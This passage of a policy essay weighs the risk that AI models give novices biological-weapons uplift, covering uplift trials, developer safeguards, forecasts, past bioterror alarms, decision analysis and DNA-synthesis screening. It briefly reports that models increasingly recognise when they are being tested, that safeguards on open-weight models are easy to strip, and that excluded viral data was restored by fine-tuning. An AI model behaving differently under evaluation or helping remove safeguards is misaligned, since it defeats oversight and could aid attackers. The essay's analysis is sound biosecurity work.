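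This affects how long the trial's result will last. Better models can correct bad advice fairly quickly but help less with poor manual skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for protection at all. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or AI. But more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the full sequence.

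Newer models still make errors in practical work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the others scored between 34% and 47%. The benchmark tests the models' advice, so it can't show whether a novice following the best model would now finish the tasks.

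Hong and colleagues didn't test trained biologists either. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people than about novices. A disgruntled virologist already has the practical skills that beginners lack and may be better at recognising a wrong answer.

### What the developers found

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models for dangerous biological skills and add protections when a model may have crossed a threshold. In 2025 all three tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

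That December OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with its Level 3 protections but judged that the model did not need Level 4, which the company had not yet fully defined. According to Transformer, Anthropic also admitted that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

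The 2025 decisions were precautions against a danger that companies could not rule out, so they are poor evidence that novices can now make weapons. They are still informative, because the protections cost money and annoy some customers, and a company has little reason to add them if its tests clearly show that a model is harmless.

Outside organisations have tested some of the underlying skills. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory procedures for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material. Anthropic used a SecureBio test in which models had to design DNA that met two requirements. Every model could meet one or the other, but none could reliably meet both.

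These results cover particular skills, but the companies themselves decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. To repeat that judgement, an outsider would need the company's unpublished results and perhaps intelligence about likely attackers. Anthropic says its own understanding of likely attackers is limited because such information is restricted. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes a reassuring score harder to trust.

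### What has changed since 2002

The public knows much more about the reasoning behind these warnings than it did about the smallpox warnings in 2002, when officials published no estimate of the risk. Anyone can now read the forecasts, change the inputs in an online version of Righetti's model, or look up how the trial measured success.

Published probabilities don't necessarily settle a decision. In Bozzette's model, vaccinating health workers was worthwhile if the chance of a large airport attack exceeded 0.2%. A panel as divided as the 77 forecasters would have had many members on each side of that threshold, though they would at least have known what they disagreed about.

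Experts had also made some explicit forecasts before. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. This is only weak evidence that the experts were wrong, because an event with a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time, and the question covered much more than biological attacks.

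Forecasts about AI have the same weakness, since there has been no AI-enabled attack to compare them with, and a decade without an attack would be likely whether the annual risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. Researchers can check forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and so far these have been inaccurate. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match the virologists, but they overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Before the trial ended, their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the three tasks, and the virologists among them predicted 40%.

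Of the 65 respondents who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their median estimate would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the mid-2025 trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still uses the original trial as evidence on laboratory work. The forecasters expect 7% of an AI-assisted group to complete the tasks if someone runs the trial again in 2026, and 11% if someone runs it in 2030.

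## How far the earlier record applies to AI

The warnings of the 1990s and 2000s give sceptics an obvious reply to the warnings about AI. Their argument from precedent has five steps:

1. Experts warned that a mass-casualty biological attack was likely or inevitable.
2. The government acted on the warnings, at great cost.
3. No such attack came.
4. The warnings were therefore wrong, and the response was too large.
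5. The warnings about AI are similar, so they deserve a smaller response.

No single author seems to set out all five steps. Mauroni comes closest in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, where he applies a 2005 critique of bioterrorism studies to AI. Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst, compares the two periods at length in a 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel*, a West Point journal, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the old warnings were mostly hype and that AI may make the new ones come true.

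### What 24 quiet years can show

Whether the years without an attack prove the warnings wrong depends on how high the stated risk was. If the chance of an attack each year is *p*, the chance of no attack in the 24 years from 2002 to 2025 is (1 − *p*)^24.

| Yearly risk of an attack | Chance of 24 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 93% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 0.5% |

The record is strong evidence against the view that an attack was almost certain. It is weak evidence for or against a yearly risk of 1%, which would still have meant about a one in five chance of an attack over the whole period.

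Suppose that in 2002 an observer thought a yearly risk of 1% and one of 10% equally likely. After 24 quiet years she should be about 91% confident in the lower figure. But if she had thought 0.3% and 1% equally likely, her confidence in the lower figure would have risen only from 50% to 54%. Current disagreements about AI are mostly over risks of that size, so the quiet years can't settle them.

Some of the old forecasts failed. Senator Bill Frist said in 2005 that an "inevitable" attack would come within ten years, according to Leitenberg's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009). William Patrick's forecast, "not if but when", had no deadline, so the absence of an attack could never refute it.

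The specialists whom Senator Richard Lugar polled were less alarmed than Frist. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported a median estimate of 10% for a major biological terrorist attack within five years and 20% within ten. Lugar himself calculated the 50% that Righetti quotes, by combining the answers about every type of weapon. If the true risk was 20% per decade, the chance of no major biological attack was 80% over one decade and 64% over two.

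Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged the experts' predictions poor because so few had answered near zero. That seems too harsh on the median respondent, who gave a quiet decade a four-in-five chance, though it is fair to the four of 79 respondents who put the ten-year risk of a biological attack at 97% or more. For illustration, Booker and colleagues also updated the survey's nuclear answers to account for the quiet years, and the average ten-year estimate fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

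The survey is weak evidence about what experts in general believed. Lugar wrote that it was "not meant to be a scientific poll". He chose the respondents himself, partly to draw attention to the spread of these weapons, and none of them thought their country was spending too much on preventing it. Other specialists, such as Brian Jenkins, had doubted the alarm from the start. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that the experts were wrong.

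### Why the years were quiet

American defences may have prevented attacks, in which case the quiet years would understate the danger. The best documented case of possible prevention is al-Qaeda's anthrax project in Afghanistan, which ended when allied troops seized its facilities in December 2001. Leitenberg found no sign that the group had restarted it by 2009. But al-Qaeda had never obtained a strain that could cause disease, so there may have been little to prevent. The troops also ended the project before most of the new biodefence money had been spent.

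Deterrence is even harder to test, because a plotter who hears about a vaccine stockpile and gives up leaves no evidence. Other countries offer a rough comparison. Most had nothing like BioWatch or the American stockpile, and they did not suffer mass-casualty biological attacks either. If American defences had been the main reason the United States avoided such attacks, some attackers would probably have turned to easier targets. This is only suggestive, since a group that hated the United States might not have wanted another target.

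The alarm could also have increased the danger. Leitenberg argued that terrorists learned from the constant predictions why biological weapons would be useful to them, though this is just as hard to test.

The other explanations are that too few people had the skill or that too few wanted to carry out an attack. Bergen's history in CTC Sentinel mostly supports the first. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters, taxed a population larger than New York City's and recruited from around the world, but it made only chlorine bombs and weak mustard gas. Several militants tried to make the poison ricin, but Bergen found none who used it in an attack.

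There is also evidence that few people want to carry out a biological attack. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, and almost none of those people has ever attacked anyone with a microbe. Killers also have easier methods. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters. Mauroni asks why a violent loner would bother with biology when he could buy a rifle. His point holds for most attackers, but not for the few who want to kill more people than a rifle can.

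The reason for the quiet years matters more for AI than their number. If attackers mainly lacked skill, a technology that supplies skill removes that obstacle, and the earlier record is a poor guide to the future. If they mainly lacked the desire to attack, AI changes less and the record applies better. Bergen doesn't separate the two explanations in this way, though his conclusion depends on attackers having lacked skill.

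### Is AI different?

Both sides of the debate over AI and bioterrorism cite Aum Shinrikyo. Sceptics point out that even a rich cult with trained scientists could not make a working biological weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* argues that a similar group with AI help could do far more damage. Both can be right, because Aum's failure shows that the work was hard without AI.

But people also said during the earlier alarm that technology was about to change everything. One of Lugar's respondents wrote in 2005, "Biological advances will make it too easy for terrorists to create weapons." The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation responded to such claims that scientific progress alone did not justify exaggerating the threat. Twenty years later, no terrorist group is known to have used those advances to kill large numbers of people. The claim that AI is different therefore needs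 evidence about what people can do with AI.

Two sceptical accounts disagree about which obstacle matters most. Mauroni takes a list of five steps an attacker must complete from Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005): get the right strain, handle it, grow it, store it while increasing production, and disperse it. Mauroni grants that an unrestricted AI model could help with the three middle steps but thinks the first and last would remain big obstacles. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, consider the skill to handle and manipulate microbes a greater barrier than obtaining materials.

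If Lentzos and colleagues are right about the main barrier and Mauroni is right about where AI could help, then AI could help most in overcoming that barrier. Neither article draws this conclusion, and so far the laboratory trial with novices gives it little support. Still, combining the sceptics' arguments does not necessarily strengthen their case.

ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, argued in 2024 that the evidence already showed that a ban on open-source language models would have been "a severe overreaction". Its paper *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* cited a RAND study that found no increase in risk from then-current models and an OpenAI study that found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4.

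ITIF was probably right about a ban at that time, but it mistakenly treated findings about one generation of models as findings about the technology as a whole. Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, whether it is reassuring or alarming. Researchers from several universities and companies still saw no immediate risk in a December 2024 review, but by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its "high" risk level, as *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts. The laboratory trial then gave a more reassuring result.

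The argument is also weak in its choice of precedent. Someone who remembers only the attacks that never came will learn to discount warnings. But the CIA repeatedly warned in 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, and senior officials gave those warnings too little weight. Bergen ends with the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A fair test would count how many of all serious warnings came true, including the ones that officials wrongly ignored.

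Bergen also finds the AI warnings more believable because they come from industry leaders rather than politicians. This is a weak reason. An executive who says his product could help kill millions risks attracting regulation, but he also makes the product sound powerful, and regulation may burden his smaller competitors more. Agencies and contractors that depended on biodefense budgets had an interest in the earlier alarm too.

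### The costs came from particular measures

Even if the earlier response was too large overall, some parts of it may not have needed to be smaller. The smallpox vaccination campaign caused heart inflammation in some healthy people, and the new laboratories created more places where an accident could happen. But the law on emergency authorisation cost very little and proved useful in a pandemic. Halving every programme in 2002 would have reduced the benefits as well as the harms.

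The most harmful decision of the period may have been one outside biodefense, the invasion of Iraq. Bergen blames it on the Bush administration's fear that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The administration also feared nuclear and chemical weapons, and historians debate its other motives, so the bioterrorism warnings can have been only part of the cause. Even a small share of those deaths would outweigh all the harm from the smallpox vaccine. A warning about chatbots would not lead to comparable action against AI, but the case shows how much the consequences of a government's fear depend on how it responds.

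The sceptics mostly recommend different measures. Leitenberg (2006), in *Bioterrorism, hyped*, complained that the government was spending most of its money "to prepare for the wrong contingency" when pandemic influenza was the greater danger. Mauroni would rather improve laboratory security and collect intelligence on particular groups. Lentzos and colleagues want a more structured risk assessment. They warn against both apathy and hyperbole, and write that the rarity of attacks is "not a reason to ignore AI".

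The precedent does support checking any proposal more carefully when people are frightened, because alarm makes governments hurry, as HHS did with the VaxGen contract.

### Who pays, and how easily a measure can be reversed

Mistakes in many AI safeguards look easier to reverse than mistakes in the main programmes of the 2000s. Neither Bergen nor Mauroni compares the two periods in this way.

| Decision | Who bears most of the cost | What reversing it involves |
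|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate health workers against smallpox | The volunteers | Stopping protects only people who have not yet had the vaccine |
| Build a high-containment laboratory | Taxpayers, and staff if there is an accident | Closing it takes time, and its staff keep their skills |
| Stockpile anthrax vaccine | Taxpayers | The government can stop replacing doses but can't recover the money |
| Filter dangerous questions to a company's own model | The company, and scientists whose questions it refuses | The company changes the software |
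| Give some biological tools only to verified users | Researchers who must apply or go without | The developer opens access to everyone |
| Release a model's weights | Anyone harmed by later misuse | Nobody can recall the copies |

A nurse who took the smallpox vaccine in 2003 accepted a physical risk mainly for other people's benefit. When a chatbot's filter wrongly blocks a biologist's question, the biologist loses time and possibly a useful result. That loss may be as hard to measure as the research that scientists gave up because of the select-agent rules. But if the filter turns out to be unnecessary, the company can remove it without having injured anybody.

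Measures that officials could easily reverse may still last for decades, as BioWatch has, because nobody wants to be blamed for ending them. An AI company's safety team would have the same reason to keep a filter. A legal rule would be harder to remove, because a legislature or regulator would have to act.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is different because it cannot be undone. Anyone who has a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Transformer similarly points out that most biological design tools are open source and that nobody can retract their existing capabilities from the internet.

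A simple calculation shows why this makes it costly to delay a precaution. Suppose that waiting a year to release a model would cost the public $50 million in lost benefits. If the model is dangerous, releasing it will cause $10 billion of harm, and a year of testing has a 50% chance of revealing the danger. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × 0.5 × $10 billion > $50 million,

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous. The break-even value is 1%. If the developer could recall the weights at the first sign of trouble and so prevent 90% of the harm, the break-even value would rise to 10%. The figures are invented, but the threshold is always lower when a mistake is permanent.

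The calculation assumes that this particular release makes a difference. If similar weights are already public, waiting has the same drawbacks but prevents almost no harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models (2024)* therefore focuses on the risk an open model adds to what people can already do. It criticised one study of AI and pandemics for not comparing the model's help with information on the internet. The same test can justify much more caution about the first open model with a dangerous new skill than about later models with the same skill.

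Some writers hold that waiting for proof is the greater error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that experts underestimate the pace of AI progress and may leave too little time to prepare. Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, wants the government to act before a failure exposes weak defences. He overstates when he describes commercial AI systems as capable of "expert-level bioweapon development", since nobody has demonstrated that in a laboratory. In his best example, which is narrower, researchers found that some of the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. An updated method then caught 97% of them.

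That work found a weakness and largely repaired it without waiting for an attack. Waiting for proof is clearly unreasonable if the proof is patients dying, but it may be reasonable if the proof is a test result. A developer could run a trial with novices, like the eight-week one, before releasing a model's weights, and could still withhold them if the result was worrying.

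## Designing policy on AI and biology that holds up if the forecasts are wrong

No government can run an experiment to find out how likely a biological attack is, and even forecasters who have studied the question give yearly risks that differ more than a hundredfold. Officials still have to rely on some forecast, but they can at least prefer measures whose results would be tolerable if that forecast is badly wrong.

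### Choosing without a reliable probability

Planners usually calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the answers. The break-even calculations for smallpox vaccination were a version of this. Their advantage was that planners only had to judge whether the probability of an attack was above or below a threshold.

Minimax regret, a decision rule that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951, doesn't require probabilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same situation. A planner lists the situations that might arise, finds the largest regret each choice could bring, and takes the choice whose largest regret is smallest. The rule's weakness is that adding a single extreme situation to the list can change the result.

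Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described another approach, robust decision making, in a 2003 book. Analysts normally agree on their assumptions and then look for the best policy. Lempert and his colleagues start from a policy and look for the assumptions that would sink it:

1. Run a computer model of the policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions.
2. Pick out the cases in which it does badly, and find what they have in common.
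3. Change the policy or add a hedge to deal with those cases.
4. Repeat, and show decision makers what each version gives up.

Policymakers want a robust policy, one that gives acceptable results whether the forecast behind it is right or wrong, even if some other policy would do better in any single future. If officials had tested the 2002 smallpox plan this way, they would have seen that vaccinating health workers in advance made sense only if an attack was either very large or quite likely.

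Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. This is a reason not to release a model's weights early or build too many laboratories. Doing nothing can also close off choices, since a country can't use a vaccine factory next year if it hasn't built one.

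In the 1960s, the engineer Ronald Howard worked out how to value information by how much it improves a decision on average. By this measure, a study that could not change anyone's choice is worth nothing.

### Adding the everyday benefits

The smallpox formula compared deaths from the vaccine with deaths from an attack. Most measures against AI-enabled attacks cost money instead, and some do good in ordinary years. Let *C* be a measure's yearly cost, *B* its yearly co-benefit, *L* the loss from an attack, *r* the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and *p* the chance of an attack in a year. On average the measure brings in *B* + *p* × *r* × *L* each year, so it pays if

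*p* > (*C* − *B*) / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a fifth of a $1 trillion loss, which is roughly the value of 100,000 lives at $10 million each. If it has no other benefits, it is worth adopting when the yearly risk of that loss exceeds 0.5%. If it also provides $600 million a year in other benefits, the threshold falls to 0.2%. The median forecast of 0.3% lies between the two, so someone who accepts that forecast should adopt the measure only if it has those other benefits.

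If a measure's benefits apart from protection against attack are worth at least as much as it costs, it is worth adopting even if the risk of attack is zero, and people can support it even if they disagree about the forecast.

The least certain number is usually *r*, the share of the loss that the measure would prevent. If that share is 2% instead of 20%, the thresholds rise to 5% and 2%, far above what most forecasters believe. Supporters of a safeguard tend to argue about how terrible an attack would be, which is often easier to answer than how much the safeguard would help. *C* should also include burdens that don't appear in any budget, such as a scientist's lost time.

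### What a wrong forecast costs

In this example, that measure, with its $600 million co-benefit, is the modest programme. A crash programme would cost $6 billion a year, have the same co-benefit and prevent 60% of the loss. The government's forecast is a risk of 0.3% a year, but the true risk may be a tenth of that or five times as high. The table gives the regret from each choice, in billions of dollars a year.

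| Choice | Forecast too high (true risk 0.03%) | About right (0.3%) | Too low (1.5%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.20 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Modest programme | 0.34 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crash programme | 5.22 | 3.80 | 0 | 5.22 |

For example, if the true risk is 1.5%, the crash programme prevents an average of $9 billion of harm a year. After adding the co-benefit and subtracting the cost, its net benefit is $3.6 billion. The modest programme's net benefit is $2.6 billion, so its regret is $1 billion.

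Minimax regret favours the modest programme. Expected value also favours it if the government's average estimate of the risk is between 0.2% and 1.25%, but favours doing nothing if the estimate is lower and the crash programme if it is higher.

The same figures can be used to estimate how much better evidence is worth. Suppose the government sees a 70% chance that the true risk is 0.3% and a 30% chance that it is 1.5%. Its best choice is the modest programme, which yields $0.92 billion a year on average. If it knew the true risk, it could switch to the crash programme when the risk was high, and the average would rise to $1.22 billion. Certainty would therefore be worth $300 million a year. No study can provide certainty, but repeating the laboratory trial with current models would presumably cost a small fraction of that sum, and forecasters have already said how much a striking result would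 change their estimates.

Evidence becomes less useful as it goes out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, one of whom pointed out that research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and had tested models built in 2022.

### Tests drawn from the earlier programmes

The record since 2001 suggests seven questions to ask of a new measure:

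- Does it do measurable good in a year without an attack? Public health laboratories did, while millions of doses of smallpox vaccine expired.
- Can officials undo it if the forecast proves wrong? They could stop vaccinating people, but not take back the heart inflammation.
- Does it end, or come up for review, on a fixed date? Material threat determinations never expire.
- Does the money follow results? Payment on delivery limited the loss on VaxGen's vaccine to about $2 million of BioShield money.
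- Does a named body track the total? Nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.
- Have the people who bear the risk agreed to it, and will someone compensate them if they come to harm? Smallpox volunteers had no federal compensation law until three months after vaccinations began.
- Does the policy say in advance what evidence would tighten or relax it? The smallpox campaign carried on after inspectors found no virus in Iraq.

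Some of these tests conflict. For example, a company will hesitate to spend ten years on a drug if the government may drop the threat from its list after five. A measure can fail a test or two and still be worth having. One country's experience with one kind of threat is also limited evidence for general rules. Co-benefits and reversibility probably deserve the most weight, because they directly reduce the losses from a wrong forecast. The other tests mostly make it easier to notice a mistake and stop spending on it.

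### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can give someone instructions, but making a virus from its genetic sequence also requires physical DNA. Most DNA suppliers already check orders. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the process at companies like his. Software compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

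Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary for two decades. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it back to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus, and call what followed a series of reactive steps. On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, sets out the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers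 are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that verified software has not cleared, except for limited offline use.

The federal policy overlaps with a new California law, and a Senate bill would add a third set of rules:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in November 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
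| Federal policy | Recipients of federal life science funding, and through them their suppliers | Takes full effect in October 2027 | Loss of funding, and exclusion for up to five years |
| California's AB 1864 | Companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state | Enacted on 30 September | Up to $1,000 in the May version |
| S. 3741 | All gene synthesis providers | Senate bill, introduced in January | The Commerce Department would write the rules |

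The federal policy does well on several of the tests. It makes a named body, NIST, responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and for testing the screening systems by attacking them. It also requires the White House to review the policy at least every four years. That interval may be too long, since AI passed the virologists' test more than four years before most forecasters expected it to. NTI wants Congress to require a review every two years.

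The policy's biggest gap is that a company that takes no federal grants can buy from a supplier that does no screening. NTI notes that such a supplier saves the expense. Gammack, who works in the industry, makes the same complaint and wants Congress to make the rules apply to everyone. He has a commercial interest in rules that burden rivals who skip screening, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks. His request still seems sound, because a company that screens voluntarily loses orders while the customers it turns away can buy elsewhere. A House bill, H.R. 10197, had reached only the committee stage, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

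Specialists gave the policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in Science, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomed the policy but warned that someone could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own, and that scientists can alter microbes without synthesising DNA. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness, which help in any pandemic.

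Screening also has to detect dangerous sequences that resemble nothing on a list. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 63 regulated agents and toxins, or about 150 including those under export controls, and predicted that AI tools would eventually design harmful sequences outside both lists. The 2024 federal framework set a deadline of 13 October 2026 for judging sequences by what they do. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed.

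California shows how a rule can go out of date. As amended in May, its bill made the 2024 framework the only valid version and ruled out later revisions, according to the California Assembly's analysis, *AB 1864* (2026). The state enacted the bill on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), and five weeks later the White House replaced the 2024 framework. If the clause survived into the final law, suppliers in California must follow a standard that the federal government has dropped. The May version's penalty of up to $1,000, reported in the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), would do little to deter a company that wanted to ignore the standard.

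Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what screening costs. Gammack says only that it is expensive to run, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a sale away. Suppose screening cost $100 million a year in total, had no other benefits and would prevent 5% of a $1 trillion loss. It would break even if the risk of that loss were 0.2% a year, so even screening that misses a lot could be worthwhile at the median forecast.

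Researchers will bear part of the cost. If 50,000 of them each lost five hours a year, at $80 an hour, the cost would be $20 million a year. Esvelt expects a heavy workload for the biosafety officers who advise them. The penalties may add to the burden, because one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. NTI regards this shared penalty as a strength, but universities could respond by forbidding work the policy allows, much as some institutions cut back their select-agent programmes in the 2000s. A quick appeals process for wrongly flagged customers would cost little and would also show NIST how often the software is wrong.

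The other doubt is whether NIST will have enough money. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford told Science that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time. CSIS had already warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened NIST's work on AI and biology. If NIST can't test the suppliers, certification will mean little more than the old promises.

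### Safeguards and tiered access for AI models

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter questions and answers, and watch for suspicious accounts. With tiered or managed access, a company opens its models' riskiest biological functions only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

The best available guess at the effect comes from the first expert survey, where the median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with both proprietary, well-guarded models and DNA screening in place. That implies a combined *r* of about 68%. With that *r*, a package costing $1 billion a year and bringing no co-benefit would break even at a risk of about 0.15%.

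The condition that models stay proprietary may be the weakest part of that estimate. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found that open-weight models are quite comparable to the best closed ones and that their safeguards are cheap and easy to remove. Someone refused by a company's chatbot may be able to use one of these models instead. If their availability cut *r* to 10%, the break-even risk would be 1%.

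Safeguards on closed models can also help identify suspicious accounts, because the company can see what its customers ask. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Five cases are weak evidence of how many people want to attack anyone, and some of these users may have had harmless reasons. But investigators can follow up on a suspicious account, which they can't do when someone runs a model on their own computer.

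Most of the burden of filters and verification falls on biologists. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and a filter that can't tell them apart will refuse both. Verification helps people at well-known universities more than those at small companies or in poorer countries, who may have trouble proving who they are. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, a report on a pandemic exercise for senior leaders, O'Prey and Teran recommended stronger guardrails but warned against undue constraints on science. An AI company could address that concern by publishing how often its filters block legitimate work and how long verification takes.

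*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different safeguard, a tamper-evident record of how a design tool produced a sequence, which a DNA supplier could check before filling an order. They think the technology is ready. The harder problems are who would run the system, how unevenly it would burden researchers, and whether institutions have enough people to read the records. The CDC had a similar staffing problem in 2008, when each inspector had about 49 laboratories.

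So far, the law mostly deals with disclosure. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that a 2025 state law, SB 53, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Two later laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a system of independent audits and a register of auditors. As CBS describes them, none of the three specifies which biological questions a company must block. Companies can therefore tighten or loosen a filter quickly when evidence changes. They can also weaken one when a competitor does, which an outside audit might at least reveal.

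### Open weights and biological data

Nobody can recall published weights, so a release fails the reversibility test, which is the argument for testing models before release. There is also a strong case for openness. Guerra calls open-weight models a central part of AI because they support open research and let organisations run a model without depending on another company.

RAND's findings support caution about releasing models that add a dangerous new skill more than they support restricting models like those already in circulation. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, though Guerra is unsure whether anyone will succeed.

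Developers can also leave dangerous data out of training. The makers of Evo, a model trained on genomes to predict and design DNA, did this with some viral data. CSIS reports that users later restored such data by training the model further. The exclusion therefore stopped only people who lacked the data or the skill to add it. That could still help against novices, who are the focus of most warnings, but it does little against a trained biologist.

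The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes two federal bills introduced in September 2026 to protect genetic databases and biotechnology companies from hostile access. As described there, neither bill would limit what data developers may use to train AI models.

Data limits are easier to reverse than a release, because a developer can add the data later. Their drawbacks are hard to predict, because the viral genomes that worry security officials are also useful for designing vaccines. A sensible limit would cover a small set of data with a clear link to transmissibility or lethality, give vetted scientists access, and lapse unless renewed.

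### Detection, clean air and masks

A measure involves no regret only if its ordinary benefits cover its cost. Participants in the Federation's meeting described early detection as "no-regret" capacity because it reduces harm across many kinds of threat, but in the regret table even the modest programme wastes $340 million a year if the risk is very low. BioWatch's ordinary benefits do not seem to cover its cost. The Federation notes that natural microbes often cause BioWatch's false alarms.

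A better system would watch for diseases that people actually catch. Hospitals and health departments would use it every winter, so their staff would learn what a normal signal looks like. BioWatch's operators have little chance to learn this for anthrax. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the government to invest in AI for surveillance and diagnosis, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. A report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026) proposes making the CDC responsible for combining data from different federal agencies. It also proposes that one office give Congress an integrated investment plan, which would answer the old complaint that nobody tracks total spending. These are recommendations, and detection still depends on yearly budgets.

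Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or kill airborne microbes of any kind. They work without a list of agents or a warning, and an attacker can't easily design a virus to get around a filter. They also work against influenza. If cleaner air in schools and nursing homes cost $1 billion a year and prevented 100 deaths a year, with each death prevented valued at $10 million, the benefits would equal the cost even without an attack.

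It is uncertain whether the equipment would prevent that many. Filters clearly remove particles, but it has been harder to show in trials in occupied buildings how many infections they prevent, because people also infect each other at close range and in places without filters. That is a reason to try the equipment in some nursing homes and compare them with others before paying to install it in all of them. The main American engineering society for ventilation published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but it is voluntary unless a building code or contract adopts it.

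Respirators are cheaper to buy in advance, and essential workers could use them on the first day of an outbreak, long before a vaccine was ready. Hospitals could take the oldest stock each year so that less of it would expire. The government has already done this with two drugs for radiation sickness. After 2009, no one had both the duty and the budget to replace the masks.

### Vaccine platforms and stockpiles

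A vaccine platform is a manufacturing method that companies can adapt to a new microbe, usually by changing one component. It has option value because the government can decide what to make after it knows what the threat is. It also has large co-benefits because it can reduce the harm from natural pandemics. Suppose a natural pandemic costing $10 trillion has a 1% chance of starting each year, and a platform costing $2 billion a year would prevent 5% of the loss. The platform would save an average of $5 billion a year, not counting any benefit in an attack.

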